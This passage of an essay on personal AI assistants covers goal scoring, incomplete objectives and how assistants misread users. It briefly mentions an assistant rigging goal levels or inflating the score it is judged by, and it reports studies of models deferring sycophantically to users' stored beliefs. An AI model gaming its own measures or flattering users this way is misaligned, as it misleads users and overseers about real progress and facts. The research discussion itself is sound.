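That score is above the expected 50, even though Labenz spends less time outside than he did before the assistant started helping, because the large drop in screen work more than makes up for the loss. Weights can change the result. If he had said in advance that time outside mattered twice as much as each of the other parts, the score would be exactly 50, and at three times as much it would be 47.4. But a person who has trouble describing an ideal state at all may have little idea whether one part of it should have a weight of two or three.

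The starting point's place on the scale also matters. In *Individualized Remotely Supervised Motor Activity Programs Promote Rehabilitation Goal Achievement*, a study of people with Rett syndrome, −1 means the person's situation before the programme and −2 means it has got worse. Someone who never changes therefore scores −1 on every goal. With three equally weighted goals, that gives an overall score of 36.3, which readers could mistake for a serious decline if they don't know how the researchers set the levels.

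*Goal Attainment Scaling in Patients With Burning Mouth Syndrome* adds that scores average 50 only if people set their goals without bias. An assistant that proposes the levels and is later judged by the score could make them easy. If the expected time outside had been four hours instead of six, with the other levels lowered to match, the same three months would have scored 59.1.

Mistakes in a single overall score are also easy to miss. *Transcutaneous vagus nerve stimulation (t-VNS)*, a paper on a treatment for temper outbursts, gives three participants the same final results of +2, +2 and +1, but lists an overall score of 68.3 for two of them and 72.8 for the third. The formula gives 72.8 for all three. Labenz's assistant should therefore show him the three separate results, and perhaps leave out the overall score.

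The assistant should also ask Labenz what he isn't willing to give up. He might say that he won't spend less time outside than he does now, skip a week of the podcast, or miss dinner with his family. The assistant would treat these as minimum conditions and check them before looking at any score. Four hours outside would then break a condition, and no reduction in screen work could make up for it. Miessler's procedure has room for such conditions because it includes asking the user what they don't want. These conditions protect only the things someone thought to mention.

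### When the measure comes apart from the goal

Even a carefully chosen criterion is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Miessler's TELOS file sets how often he would ideally contact the people close to him, and when he falls behind, a score at the bottom of his screen drops. He could raise the score by having a program message all his friends on a schedule, but he says this shouldn't count because he wouldn't have done the work. When someone sees a flower, thinks of a friend and writes to say so, the friend appreciates the effort. The same message from a scheduled program loses its value because it involves no effort.

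Miessler could count only the messages he writes himself. That would rule out the scheduled program, but he could still raise the number by writing a dozen hurried notes on a Sunday night.

Labenz's remarks about presents suggest that asking his friends to rate the messages wouldn't settle it either. He uses Claude to help him think of gifts, and believes the conversation still counts as thought. He is much less sure about a system that would choose and send every birthday present without him thinking about the recipient, even if his friends and family rated its presents higher than his own choices.

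Labenz also asked how Miessler keeps the assistant from inflating the score. Miessler said the assistant mostly knows about his relationships from what he tells it, but he didn't describe a safeguard. The score also drops when he hasn't updated the relevant file for a while, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean he has neglected his friends.

### What the list leaves out

A list of goals can have an excellent measure for every entry and still omit something important, as most of the business students' lists did. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens when a capable system keeps improving the things on the list and ignores the rest.

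In this model, a person cares about *L* features of the world and always prefers more of each. A function *U* gives the total value of any combination of features. Resources are limited, so only some combinations are possible. The person gives the system a goal that mentions fewer than *L* of the features, and the system keeps changing the world to do better on that goal.

Their example is a company that recommends online content and cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of its community, but tells its system only about the first two. The same formulas can describe Labenz. Suppose he cares about exercise, time outside, friendships and the podcast, but lists only exercise and time outside. The total value is the sum of the four amounts. The limit on his time and energy is that the squares of the amounts can't add up to more than 100, so each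 additional point of any one of them uses more of his time and energy than the last.

| | Exercise | Time outside | Friendships | Podcast | Listed two | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the assistant helps him a lot, because he badly lacked exercise and fresh air. After the halfway point, the listed total keeps rising while his life gets worse. An assistant that tracked only the listed total would have no reason to stop.

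Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system reaches a stable state, every unlisted feature will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the system could still trade some of that feature for more of something on the list. They also prove that under certain conditions, optimising any incomplete list will eventually push the total value below any given level. One condition is that going far enough in any direction always leads to something either impossible or undesirable. Another is that at least one unlisted feature can fall low enough to reduce the total that far. In the Labenz example, friendships and the podcast can't go below zero, so the total stops falling at 14.1. Debt or illness might have no such limit.

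The proof also assumes that the list never changes and that nobody intervenes. An assistant that manages a calendar can't optimize nearly as hard as the system in the model, and Labenz would notice if his podcast disappeared. The danger is greater for slow losses that are easy to overlook, such as a friend who gradually stops calling.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to forbid the system from changing anything that isn't on the list. Any gain on the list is then a real gain, provided the goal weighs the listed features as the person does. But someone has to work out what the unlisted features are, and the rule can also block useful changes. In the Labenz example, it would prevent any improvement, because his friendships and podcast already use all the capacity that exercise and time outside would need.

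The other remedy is to revise the list regularly. The researchers define the sensitivity of a feature as the value of a little more of it, divided by how much of the limited resources it uses up:

sensitivity of *i* = (∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ)

where *s*ᵢ is the amount of feature *i* and *C* measures the use of resources. For Labenz this comes to 1/(2*s*ᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for exercise and time outside, and about 0.07 for friendships and the podcast, so he listed the right things. At the halfway point it is 0.1 for all four, and his list no longer picks out what he is short of.

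Small improvements on the list are guaranteed to improve the person's life as a whole if the list contains the most sensitive features, the system doesn't waste resources, and it changes things slowly compared with how often the person reviews the list. If the system might waste resources, the only plan that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

The two remedies work best together. At each review, the person lists the most and least sensitive features, and the system trades one for the other while keeping everything else fixed. Labenz could first trade some time on the podcast for exercise, which would bring both to 5, and then trade some time with friends for time outside. All four would then be at 5, for a total of 20, the highest possible.

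Nobody can write down Labenz's real *U*, but the calculation suggests asking him at each review, "What are you most short of now, and what could you spare?" His answer will change as the assistant succeeds, so a list that was right in June can be harmful by December even if he hasn't changed his mind about anything.

Employment contracts never cover every situation, and workers fill the gaps with their knowledge of what their community considers wrong. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that AI systems will need the same ability. That ability would keep Labenz's assistant from clearing his Saturday by removing a friend's birthday party from his calendar without telling the friend. But the assistant couldn't tell from shared rules of conduct whether he would rather record an episode or go for a run, so he would still have to review the list.

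### Goals that resist criteria

Some goals have no satisfactory measure. In *How I Think About AI*, Miessler (2026) accepts that people can't test a design the way they test code, and proposes that they judge it by how they feel when they look at it. He calls the feeling of unexpected rightness "euphoric surprise" and trusts it more than any other measure, though he concedes that it can be wrong. This test may work for a web page, which its designer can take in at a glance. It works less well for a way of life, because surprise depends on novelty. Our user's fortieth walk home with her daughter may be exactly what she wants without surprising her.

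Strivings are also hard to write criteria for because they have no end point, while PAI's criteria describe what "done" looks like. For example, a person never finishes staying close to their parents, so the assistant can test only whether steps towards that, such as planning a visit, are done.

Measuring progress toward other goals can make them harder to achieve. Our user wants her nine-year-old daughter to talk to her. If an assistant counted how often the girl confided in her each week, the user might start asking questions to raise the count, and her daughter would probably notice.

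An assistant can still protect the conditions such a goal depends on. "No meeting overlaps the walk home from school on term-time Tuesdays" is eleven words long and either true or false, so it meets Miessler's standard. The assistant can also silence her notifications during the walk. It shouldn't score the walk itself, but once or twice a term it could ask how Tuesdays are going and record her answer in her own words. If she says her daughter now prefers to walk with friends, the assistant can help her look for another time to talk.

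The same division of work would suit Miessler's friendships. If a friend is having an operation on Friday, the assistant can remind Miessler on Thursday and keep ten minutes free for him to write the message himself.

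## How an assistant comes to hold a wrong picture of its user

An assistant might keep ten minutes free for its user to message a friend because its user model contains the entry "close to Martin". If the entry is wrong, the user loses ten minutes. A wrong entry such as "puts her career first" can do far more harm, because the assistant may consult it in dozens of later decisions. Errors like this usually start when the assistant makes a sensible guess from little evidence and later treats it as something the user said.

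### Three late evenings

Sam is a 27-year-old accountant at a large firm who plays in a band at weekends. In his first week with a new assistant, his calendar shows him at the office until nine on three evenings. The assistant considers whether he wants a promotion.

People who want a promotion probably stay late at work a little more often, but people also stay late because of a deadline, a sick colleague or a broken boiler at home. Suppose Sam, the user, is 1.2 times as likely to stay late on three evenings if he wants a promotion as if he doesn't. By Bayes' rule, an assistant that sees him do so multiplies its starting odds that he wants one by 1.2.

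The assistant knows nothing yet about Sam's ambitions, so it must take its starting odds from a group he belongs to. If 70% of young accountants at large firms want a promotion, the odds start at 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33, and the three evenings raise them to 2.8, a probability of 74%. But Sam is also an amateur musician. If only 30% of amateur musicians want a promotion and the assistant starts from that group instead, the same three evenings raise the probability from 30% to 34%.

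The late evenings changed the estimate by four percentage points, while the choice of group changed it by forty. If the assistant tells Sam, "You've been working late, so I think you're aiming for a promotion", it gives the wrong reason for its belief. Stronger evidence would make the group matter less. If Sam applied for a senior post, and people who want a promotion were 20 times as likely to do that as people who don't, the estimate would rise to 98% from one starting point and 90% from the other.

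An estimate of 74% is reasonable. If the figure for the group is accurate, the assistant will be right about roughly three in four such users. But the assistant is projecting if it plans Sam's week as though he had told it he wanted a promotion, because he may be one of the users who don't.

### How a guess turns into a fact

An assistant can't reread a year of calendar entries before every reply, so it condenses them. At the end of the week it might write, "Ambitious, working towards promotion." That summary leaves out the 74%, the three evenings and the assumption about accountants.

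A month later, Sam asks whether he should go to a weekend conference or play a concert with his band. In a new session, the assistant reads the note and recommends the conference. If Sam goes, the assistant may count this as further evidence of ambition, even though he went partly because of its advice.

The lost uncertainty also compounds across guesses. Suppose a plan relies on three independent guesses about Sam, each 74% likely to be right. The chance that all three are right is 0.74³, or about 41%, but an assistant that reads them as facts will act as if the plan were safe.

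A summary can also drop the situation in which a preference applied. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with MemPABench, in which AI agents help four simulated users over four months. The users are based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, with their names changed so the agents couldn't rely on having read about them.

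One of these users asked an agent, during a personal conversation, to deal with one task at a time. The agent's memory file recorded this as a general rule. The user later corrected the agent at work, but the file recorded the correction only as an exception for closely related items. In a later test at work, the user wanted the agent to organise several topics together. With three of the four language models tested, the agent handled them one at a time on every attempt.

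### Filling the gaps with a stereotype

The largest test so far gives discouraging evidence on whether an assistant relies less on groups as it learns more about the individual, as it seems natural to expect.

A digital twin is a language model that uses detailed information about a real person to answer questions as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, finances and background. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and gave the twins the questions from those studies. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

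Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. The correlation measures how well the twins predicted which people would answer higher or lower than others.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
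| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The hundreds of extra answers did not significantly improve accuracy over age, income, religion and similar demographics, but they did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues show how this can happen using an example of two people with similar backgrounds who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that has only their demographics might answer 3 for both. A model that has their full profiles might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still off by one point for each.

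The twins' answers were much closer to those of the demographic models (an average gap of 0.13) than to those of the people themselves (0.25). That comparison is a little unfair, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. An earlier test of the same twins implies that people match their own previous answers with an accuracy of about 0.82, so no twin could be expected to reach perfect accuracy. But the twins' answers also varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and random variation in people's answers may explain only part of that difference.

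Most of the tests used GPT-4.1, but newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, so an assistant that worked this way would probably serve other users less well.

Personal information can still be useful. In the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, a few past choices made an agent clearly more accurate because they were about the same kind of lottery. Five hundred answers about other matters helped much less with new questions. An assistant could therefore know Sam's taste in music, diet and sleeping habits, and still be relying on little more than a stereotype when it guesses whether he wants a promotion.

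### Mistaking its own preferences for the user's

The false consensus effect is people's tendency to overestimate how many others would choose as they do. *People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2024) tested four language models from early 2024 for this effect. In one story, a class votes on whether to write term papers individually or in teams of three. The researchers had each model play a student, told it which option it had chosen, and asked how many people would agree.

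Claude 3 Opus estimated that 60% of people would prefer individual papers when it had "chosen" them, and 40% when it had "chosen" teamwork. GPT-4's estimate hardly changed in this story, but each of the four models showed the effect in three of the four stories, generally less strongly than people do. A person's own choice is at least one example of what people choose, which partly justifies reasoning this way. That justification doesn't apply to the models, because the researchers had assigned their choices.

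Companies have replaced those models, but a similar error appeared in a newer experiment, on a task closer to an assistant's work. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI agents negotiate over five issues, such as the terms of a job offer. Each agent had a private table of how many points each issue was worth to its side. The researchers then gave the transcripts to a language model and asked it what mattered most to one of the negotiators.

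The model reading the transcript had its own table, which contained no evidence about the negotiator. When this table matched the negotiator's, the model correctly named the negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time. When the researchers inverted the model's table, its accuracy fell to 51.6%, although the conversation was the same. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

In a comparison where the table was neither matched nor inverted, the model scored 53.8%. Most of the difference therefore came from extra correct answers when the reader shared the negotiator's priorities, and those answers did not reflect better understanding. An assistant could likewise seem to understand users who fit its default assumptions, and testing it mainly on such users would give a misleadingly good result.

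Other details mattered less. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in a more assertive or accommodating tone changed accuracy by about five points. Describing the negotiator as senior or junior left accuracy unchanged, although the model predicted that senior negotiators would hold out for slightly more. The experiment used only one language model to read the messages, so it needs repeating with others.

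A consumer assistant has habits from its training. In MemPABench, agents had to choose how to help each user, for instance how much to explain and when to ask before acting. Li and colleagues examined the preferences that had changed or that differed between work and home, and found that most of the agents' wrong choices were the same ones the language model made with no memory of the user.

### Reading too much into a choice

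An assistant can also misread what its user does. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models learned that people had chosen 28 units of an invented currency, the Tenit, over 26 units of another, the Tana. The larger number is enough to explain that choice, so the choice doesn't show which currency people would prefer in equal amounts.

ChatGPT-4o treated it as a preference for Tenits in every explanation it wrote. The models also picked a safe option more often when it paid out in the currency people had chosen. This bias was almost as strong as when people had shown a preference between the currencies (effect sizes of 0.72 and 0.82). If Sam took a Saturday job for £200 over a Sunday job for £180, an assistant could make the same mistake and note that he likes to work on Saturdays.

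Language models also tend to assume that people choose more rationally than they do. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models from 2024 to predict people's choices in nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rule of always picking the gamble with the higher average payout, while GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with it when the model reasoned step by step. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, GPT-4o gave less rational answers, which were closer to people's actual choices.

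If an assistant assumes that Sam plans his time well, it will take three late evenings as a sign that he decided to work late. But he may have underestimated how long his work takes. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the assistant has assumed a planner that makes no mistakes, so it has to explain everything Sam does by what he wants.

People have trouble spotting this error because they make it too. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to infer what people liked from what they chose, its conclusions had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human judges. Sam's friends might find the promotion theory as convincing as the assistant does.

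The digital twins had the same weakness. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly, unlike the people they represented. They also failed to show the compromise effect, people's tendency to prefer a middle option. They showed a strong default effect, a tendency to stay with the option already selected, in a famous experiment but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the language model's training data included descriptions of the famous experiment. A developer who checks an assistant against well-known human biases may therefore overestimate how well it understands ordinary mistakes.

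### Using a true fact in the wrong place

A correct entry about the user can still mislead the assistant if it's irrelevant to the request. For example, knowing that Sam plays the bass doesn't help the assistant explain how to unblock a sink.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,700 test questions to measure how often assistants bring up personal details unnecessarily. On questions unrelated to anything the user cared about, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding such details when it had no memory. Its score fell to 69 with a simple system that looked up past messages, and to between 26 and 32 with three more elaborate memory systems that extract or organise information about the user.

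A model without memory gets a near-perfect score because it has no personal details to bring in, so the differences between the memory systems are more informative. The systems returned something from memory even when nothing in it was relevant. The language models then gave those memories more than twice as much weight, relative to their length, as the user's question.

Across all the tests, adding memory lowered scores by 26% to 61%. About half of the questions tested whether the assistant's answers to related questions were too similar. Overly similar answers are a nuisance, but they don't necessarily mean the assistant has misunderstood its user.

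An assistant can also wrongly apply a preference from one part of a person's life to another. In MemPABench, a memory file helped agents learn what users wanted but also made them apply it too widely. In the 18 cases where users wanted different treatment at work and at home, agents with a memory file got both settings right only 14% of the time, compared with 22% for agents with no memory. The agents with a memory file carried the preference from one setting into the other in 27% of cases.

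### Keeping a fact after it has expired

Suppose Sam's band breaks up in May. The assistant may keep his Saturdays free for months afterward, because it has no sign that a once-certain fact is now out of date.

MemPABench included five changes of preference for each user. For example, after a message went out too early, a user who had let the agent act alone might require it to ask first. Agents with a memory file chose correctly both before and after a change only 25% of the time, and agents without memory did so 11% of the time. An agent also fails this test if it never learned the original preference, so outdated entries don't explain all of the failures. An agent that always behaves the same way will get at least one of the two choices wrong.

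An assistant can't always tell whether what its user wants has changed. *Acquiring Semantic Knowledge for User Model Updates via Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023), an early study of how assistants might update what they know, distinguishes changes in a person's circumstances, state of mind and goals. If Sam skips band practice, he may have a deadline, be in a bad mood, or have lost interest in the band. Only the last is a reason to rewrite the assistant's entry about his interest in the band. An assistant can misjudge its user by revising its picture after every exception or by never revising it.

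### Why "yes, that's me" proves little

If an assistant tries to catch these errors by showing the user an entry and asking if it is right, a yes is weak evidence that it is. The psychologist Bertram Forer showed why in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). He gave 39 of his students a personality test and, a week later, handed them all the same description, most of it from an astrology book, as if it were individual. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

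Forer's description included claims that almost anyone would accept, for example that the reader had a lot of unused ability and was sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved. Psychologists call the tendency to accept such descriptions the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum.

Sam would probably accept an entry such as "Sam wants his work to be recognised but doesn't want it to take over his life", because it sounds perceptive, is mildly flattering, and fits most people with a job. The same worry applies to the ratings in the Tempo trial. Nearly all the participants were students or researchers, so a striving about establishing oneself professionally might have suited most of them. Their ratings can't show how many of the strivings would have fitted another participant equally well.

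A no is usually more informative than a yes. People easily accept vague descriptions of themselves, so when someone rejects one, the assistant should generally believe them. Sam rules something out when he says "I've never wanted to manage people", but the assistant learns nothing new when he says "I suppose I do like a challenge".

### Checks that an entry can fail

Held-out choices are a better test than recognition, but only if there is a baseline to compare the results with. The digital twins reached an accuracy of 0.748, but a model with no information about the person reached 0.734. Similarly, an assistant that correctly predicts Sam will work late in the last week of March may be relying only on general knowledge about accountants.

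Another person's profile makes a good control. Suppose the assistant predicts 20 of Sam's choices from his own profile and gets 15 right. It then predicts the same 20 choices from the profile of another young accountant at his firm. If it gets 14 right, Sam's profile has contributed almost nothing specific to him. The other person should resemble Sam in age and occupation, because a retired farmer's profile would probably do much worse, but that would show only that the assistant can distinguish a young accountant from a retired farmer.

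The same control can test whether users recognize their own profiles. A developer could take the profiles of Sam and four similar people, remove names and other obvious clues, and ask Sam which one describes him. He would pick his own one time in five by chance. If a large group of users did no better than that, their profiles would be too vague to distinguish them from similar people.

Before storing an entry, the assistant should also ask what Sam could do that would count against it. "Values growth" would fit whether he applied for a promotion, refused one or left to study the bass, so it can't help the assistant predict what he'll do. "Wants a promotion this year" is more useful because his behavior could count against it. Suppose a senior post opens and Sam doesn't apply, which is four times as likely if he doesn't want a promotion as if he does. The assistant should then lower its confidence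 in the entry from 74% to 41%.

### Recording where an entry came from

An assistant can run these checks only if it has kept the evidence. It could record its guess about Sam like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Sam's own words | "Stuck here till nine again, year-end" (4 March) |
| Observation | At the office until nine on 3, 4 and 6 March |
| Inference | May want a promotion |
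| Source of the inference | Mostly an assumption about young accountants |
| Confidence | 34% to 74%, depending on the comparison group |
| Evidence that would count against it | Doesn't apply when a senior post opens |
| Review | Mid-April, when the year-end accounts are finished |

If the assistant kept Sam's words separate from its inference, it could see in a later session that he never mentioned promotion. His message also suggests another explanation for the late evenings, which the summary "ambitious, working towards promotion" would have left out.

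Researchers have tested parts of this approach, but none of the experiments above compared an assistant that kept such records with one that didn't. Confidence figures supplied by the language model itself have been a poor guide to accuracy. In the negotiation experiment, the model's stated confidence averaged 0.54 when it had identified the top priority correctly and 0.52 when it hadn't. A user who checked only low-confidence entries would have missed many of the errors. Confidence should instead be based on something an outsider can inspect, such as how often similar entries have turned out to be right.

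Storing quotations isn't enough either. One of the memory systems in MemPABench saved users' messages word for word, but agents that used it chose the right way to help 49.9% of the time, compared with 49.6% for agents with no memory. The system rarely found the relevant message when the agent needed it. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder. The system found the reminder but not the objection, and the agent kept sending reminders.

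A correct entry does help if the agent sees it at the right moment. When the researchers showed agents the user's current preference directly, the agents chose correctly at least 96% of the time, but they didn't always act on that choice. One agent correctly chose to hide its reasoning, then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons.

Another remedy is to filter out irrelevant memories before the language model reads them. Hu and colleagues tried several ways of filtering and compressing memories. These methods reduced needless personal references somewhat but often made the assistant worse at using relevant memories.

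Review dates depend on the user's patience with questions. Chen and colleagues showed 13 people written conversations in which an assistant tries to find out why a man called John hasn't followed his exercise plan. In some versions, the assistant keeps asking for reasons until it reaches one of his values, such as comfort. Most participants found this annoying or beside the point. They also found it odd when the assistant asked whether a lapse was a one-off, and thought it sounded passive-aggressive or sarcastic when it acknowledged John's values.

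The participants only read these conversations, and the sample was small, with a narrow range of ages. The researchers aren't sure what caused the reaction. The questions may have sounded like demands for an excuse or become too personal too quickly.

Participants did like it when the assistant offered a suggestion, so a gentler kind of review might have the assistant ask about its own next step. For example, it could ask Sam, "Shall I stop keeping Saturdays free for the band?" His answer would show whether the entry is out of date, without him having to explain whether music still matters to him.

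### When an assistant infers too little

An assistant that stored only what its user had said would be tiresome. Sam would have to tell it every week not to book anything during band practice, even though he had declined ten such invitations in a row. Li and colleagues point out that repeated questions and needless confirmations burden the user even when the agent completes every task correctly.

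If the assistant refused to infer anything about Sam, it would fall back on its default behaviour, which is also a guess about what people want. In MemPABench, the agents' defaults suited the users 50% of the time, barely better than the 45% expected from choosing at random. A memory file raised this to 59%, even though it also caused agents to apply some preferences too widely. Users would probably accept a few misapplied preferences in return, as long as the mistakes did little harm.

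Developers have tried to write rules for this balance. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally and to attend to the goals behind them. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec direct models to address what a user implies, within reason, without overstepping. Neither rule settles what to do about Sam, because reasonable people could disagree about whether a 74% chance that he wants a promotion is enough to act on.

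As with asking questions, the right choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the firm announces a senior post, the assistant can mention it to Sam on a guess that has only a 34% chance of being right, because he can ignore the message in two seconds. It shouldn't turn down a concert on his behalf even with a 74% chance of being right, because the band might find another bass player.

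## How the assistant's picture can change the user's goals

Suppose the assistant keeps its note that Sam, the accountant who plays the bass, is "ambitious, working towards promotion". For six months it recommends conferences and brings up his career whenever he asks how to spend a weekend. In October, Sam applies for a senior post. The note now predicts what he does, and he would agree that it describes him. But it was only a guess in March, and it may have come true because the assistant kept acting on it.

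An assistant could change a user's goals by asking questions that assume an answer, suggesting goals, repeating its description of the user, or agreeing with something the user only half meant. Most of the experiments below measured memories, attitudes to advice or the assistant's own answers, so they are indirect evidence about goals.

### Questions that contain the answer

The question "What's holding you back from going for promotion?" assumes that Sam wants one. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested how questions like this affect people's memories.

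Two hundred people watched a silent video of a shop robbery. Three groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading. One asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The first group filled in a form, the second answered a chatbot that followed a script, and the third talked to a chatbot built on a language model. The researchers had told the third group's chatbot to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. If someone said yes to the camera question, it told them they were correct and praised their attention to detail. A control group answered no misleading questions. Everyone then took a memory test, and again a week later.

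| Group | False details remembered at once | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Agreeing chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Misleading questions on a form doubled the number of false memories. Asking the same questions in a scripted chat made no significant further difference, but a chatbot that agreed with people added about ten percentage points. People who had talked to the agreeing chatbot were also about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group, and were still more confident a week later. Over that week, the gap in false memories between the two groups narrowed from 26 points to 16 because the control group's memories got worse.

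Ordinary assistants aren't instructed to confirm whatever a witness says, so the experiment can't show how often they would do so. Anyone can also replay a video to check what happened, but Sam has no recording to check if he comes to believe that he has always wanted a promotion. He may not even be misremembering, since some preferences form only when someone asks about them. An open question, such as "What would you change about work, if anything?", would give him less to agree with.

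### Goals that are easier to accept than to replace

If the assistant suggests "Get promoted by next summer", Sam can accept it with one tap, but to replace it he has to work out what he wants instead. Some participants in the Tempo trial could see that an inferred goal was wrong but couldn't say what their goal actually was.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested how readily people accept suggestions from an AI system that knows them, though the suggestions weren't about goals. At the end of a five-day trial at Google DeepMind, participants had to find new uses for a household item. An AI system suggested uses, some impossible, and participants believed part of their bonus depended on giving plausible ones.

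People who had used a chatbot with a memory of their conversations accepted about as many impossible ideas as people whose chatbot had no memory (Cohen's *d* = 0.05), but slightly more plausible ones (*d* = 0.17). Cohen's *d* is the difference between groups divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The difference for plausible ideas could be chance, because it came from an exploratory analysis that didn't correct for the number of tests. If it holds up, it matters for goals, because an assistant's wrong guess about what someone wants will usually sound plausible. For example, many accountants might accept a wrong guess that they want to get promoted.

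### Agreement with a remembered remark

After a bad Tuesday in March, Sam tells the assistant that he should quit accounting and play music full-time. By Friday he has forgotten saying it, but the assistant has saved "wants to leave accounting for music". In May he asks whether to take a tax exam. The assistant replies that the exam may not be worth the effort, given his plans. Sam might correct the assistant, or he might start to believe that he does plan to leave accounting.

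Language models lean towards what they remember of a user's views, even on questions of fact. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three models on factual questions, with and without a remembered remark that pointed to the wrong answer. In one example, the user recalls learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. Adding such remarks lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 56.1% to 40.2% and raised its rate of errors in the direction of the remark from 24.3% to 52.3%. Remembered views may sway a model even more on whether Sam should leave accounting, because that question has no correct answer.

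Conversations with real users show a similar pattern. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong every time. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers and agreed with the majority of three human judges about four times in five.

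Each model answered without any information about the user, with the student's past conversations, and with a short profile condensed from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no information | Change with past conversations | Change with a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
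| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, a summary of the person led to much more agreement than the conversations it came from. Some of the increase may have come from the instruction to personalise the answer, which accompanied the summary. But consumer assistants combine stored notes with similar instructions, so their users could get the same effect.

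The models also explained political topics in a way closer to a student's own views, but only when they had correctly inferred those views. An assistant that understands its user better may therefore reflect more of the user's opinions.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models a harder test. Each of 18 models received a list of memories about a user, followed by a neutral question that deserved an objective answer. The median model deferred to the user's stored beliefs or self-image on 97.8% of the questions. GPT-5.2 deferred least often, on 59%, while Claude Opus 4.5 deferred on 87.5% and Gemini 3 Pro on all of them. Models deferred most often on questions that invited them to confirm the user's self-image, though only by two or three percentage points.

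These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a question as failed if any one of three answers was bad. Still, failures fell substantially when they removed the memories. In a further test, giving the models only the memories that closely resembled the question reduced sycophantic failures from 88% to 14%, but it raised the rate at which they failed to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%. With this filter, Sam could avoid hearing about his musical plans, but he would have to keep reminding the assistant about band practice.

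All three experiments measured what models write, which Sam could ignore. But there is some evidence that AI advice influences people. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic advice made people less inclined to act considerately in a conflict, and in which people reported following an AI system's advice about health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. They also cite one in which people were less likely to adopt moral advice when the AI system justified it badly, so people don't accept everything. To show that an assistant's agreement makes a passing wish last, researchers would have to record the wish when someone first mentions it, vary how often the assistant brings it up, and ask about it again months later.

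### Five days of relationship advice

In the Google DeepMind trial, Akbulut and colleagues analysed data from 992 people who talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Each day had a set topic, such as personal boundaries or how people show affection.

Participants first filled in a long questionnaire about their personality, lifestyle and life events. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots. The control chatbot had no information about them and no memory of earlier conversations. The survey chatbot had a written profile based on the questionnaire. The memory chatbot had a summary of earlier conversations, which grew each day.

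Most of the changes happened in all three groups. With each session, people felt closer to the chatbot (*d* = 0.19 per session) and found it more competent (0.15) and more useful (0.12). They described their conversations as deeper and more intimate (0.12), and they became more willing to act on its advice (0.08). Four increases of 0.19 in closeness add up to about 0.76, while the average difference between either personalised group and the control group was less than 0.1.

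The table compares the personalised groups with the control group. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Outcome | Memory (*d*) | Survey profile (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot, average over five days | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Willingness to act on its advice, first day | −0.35* | −0.41* |
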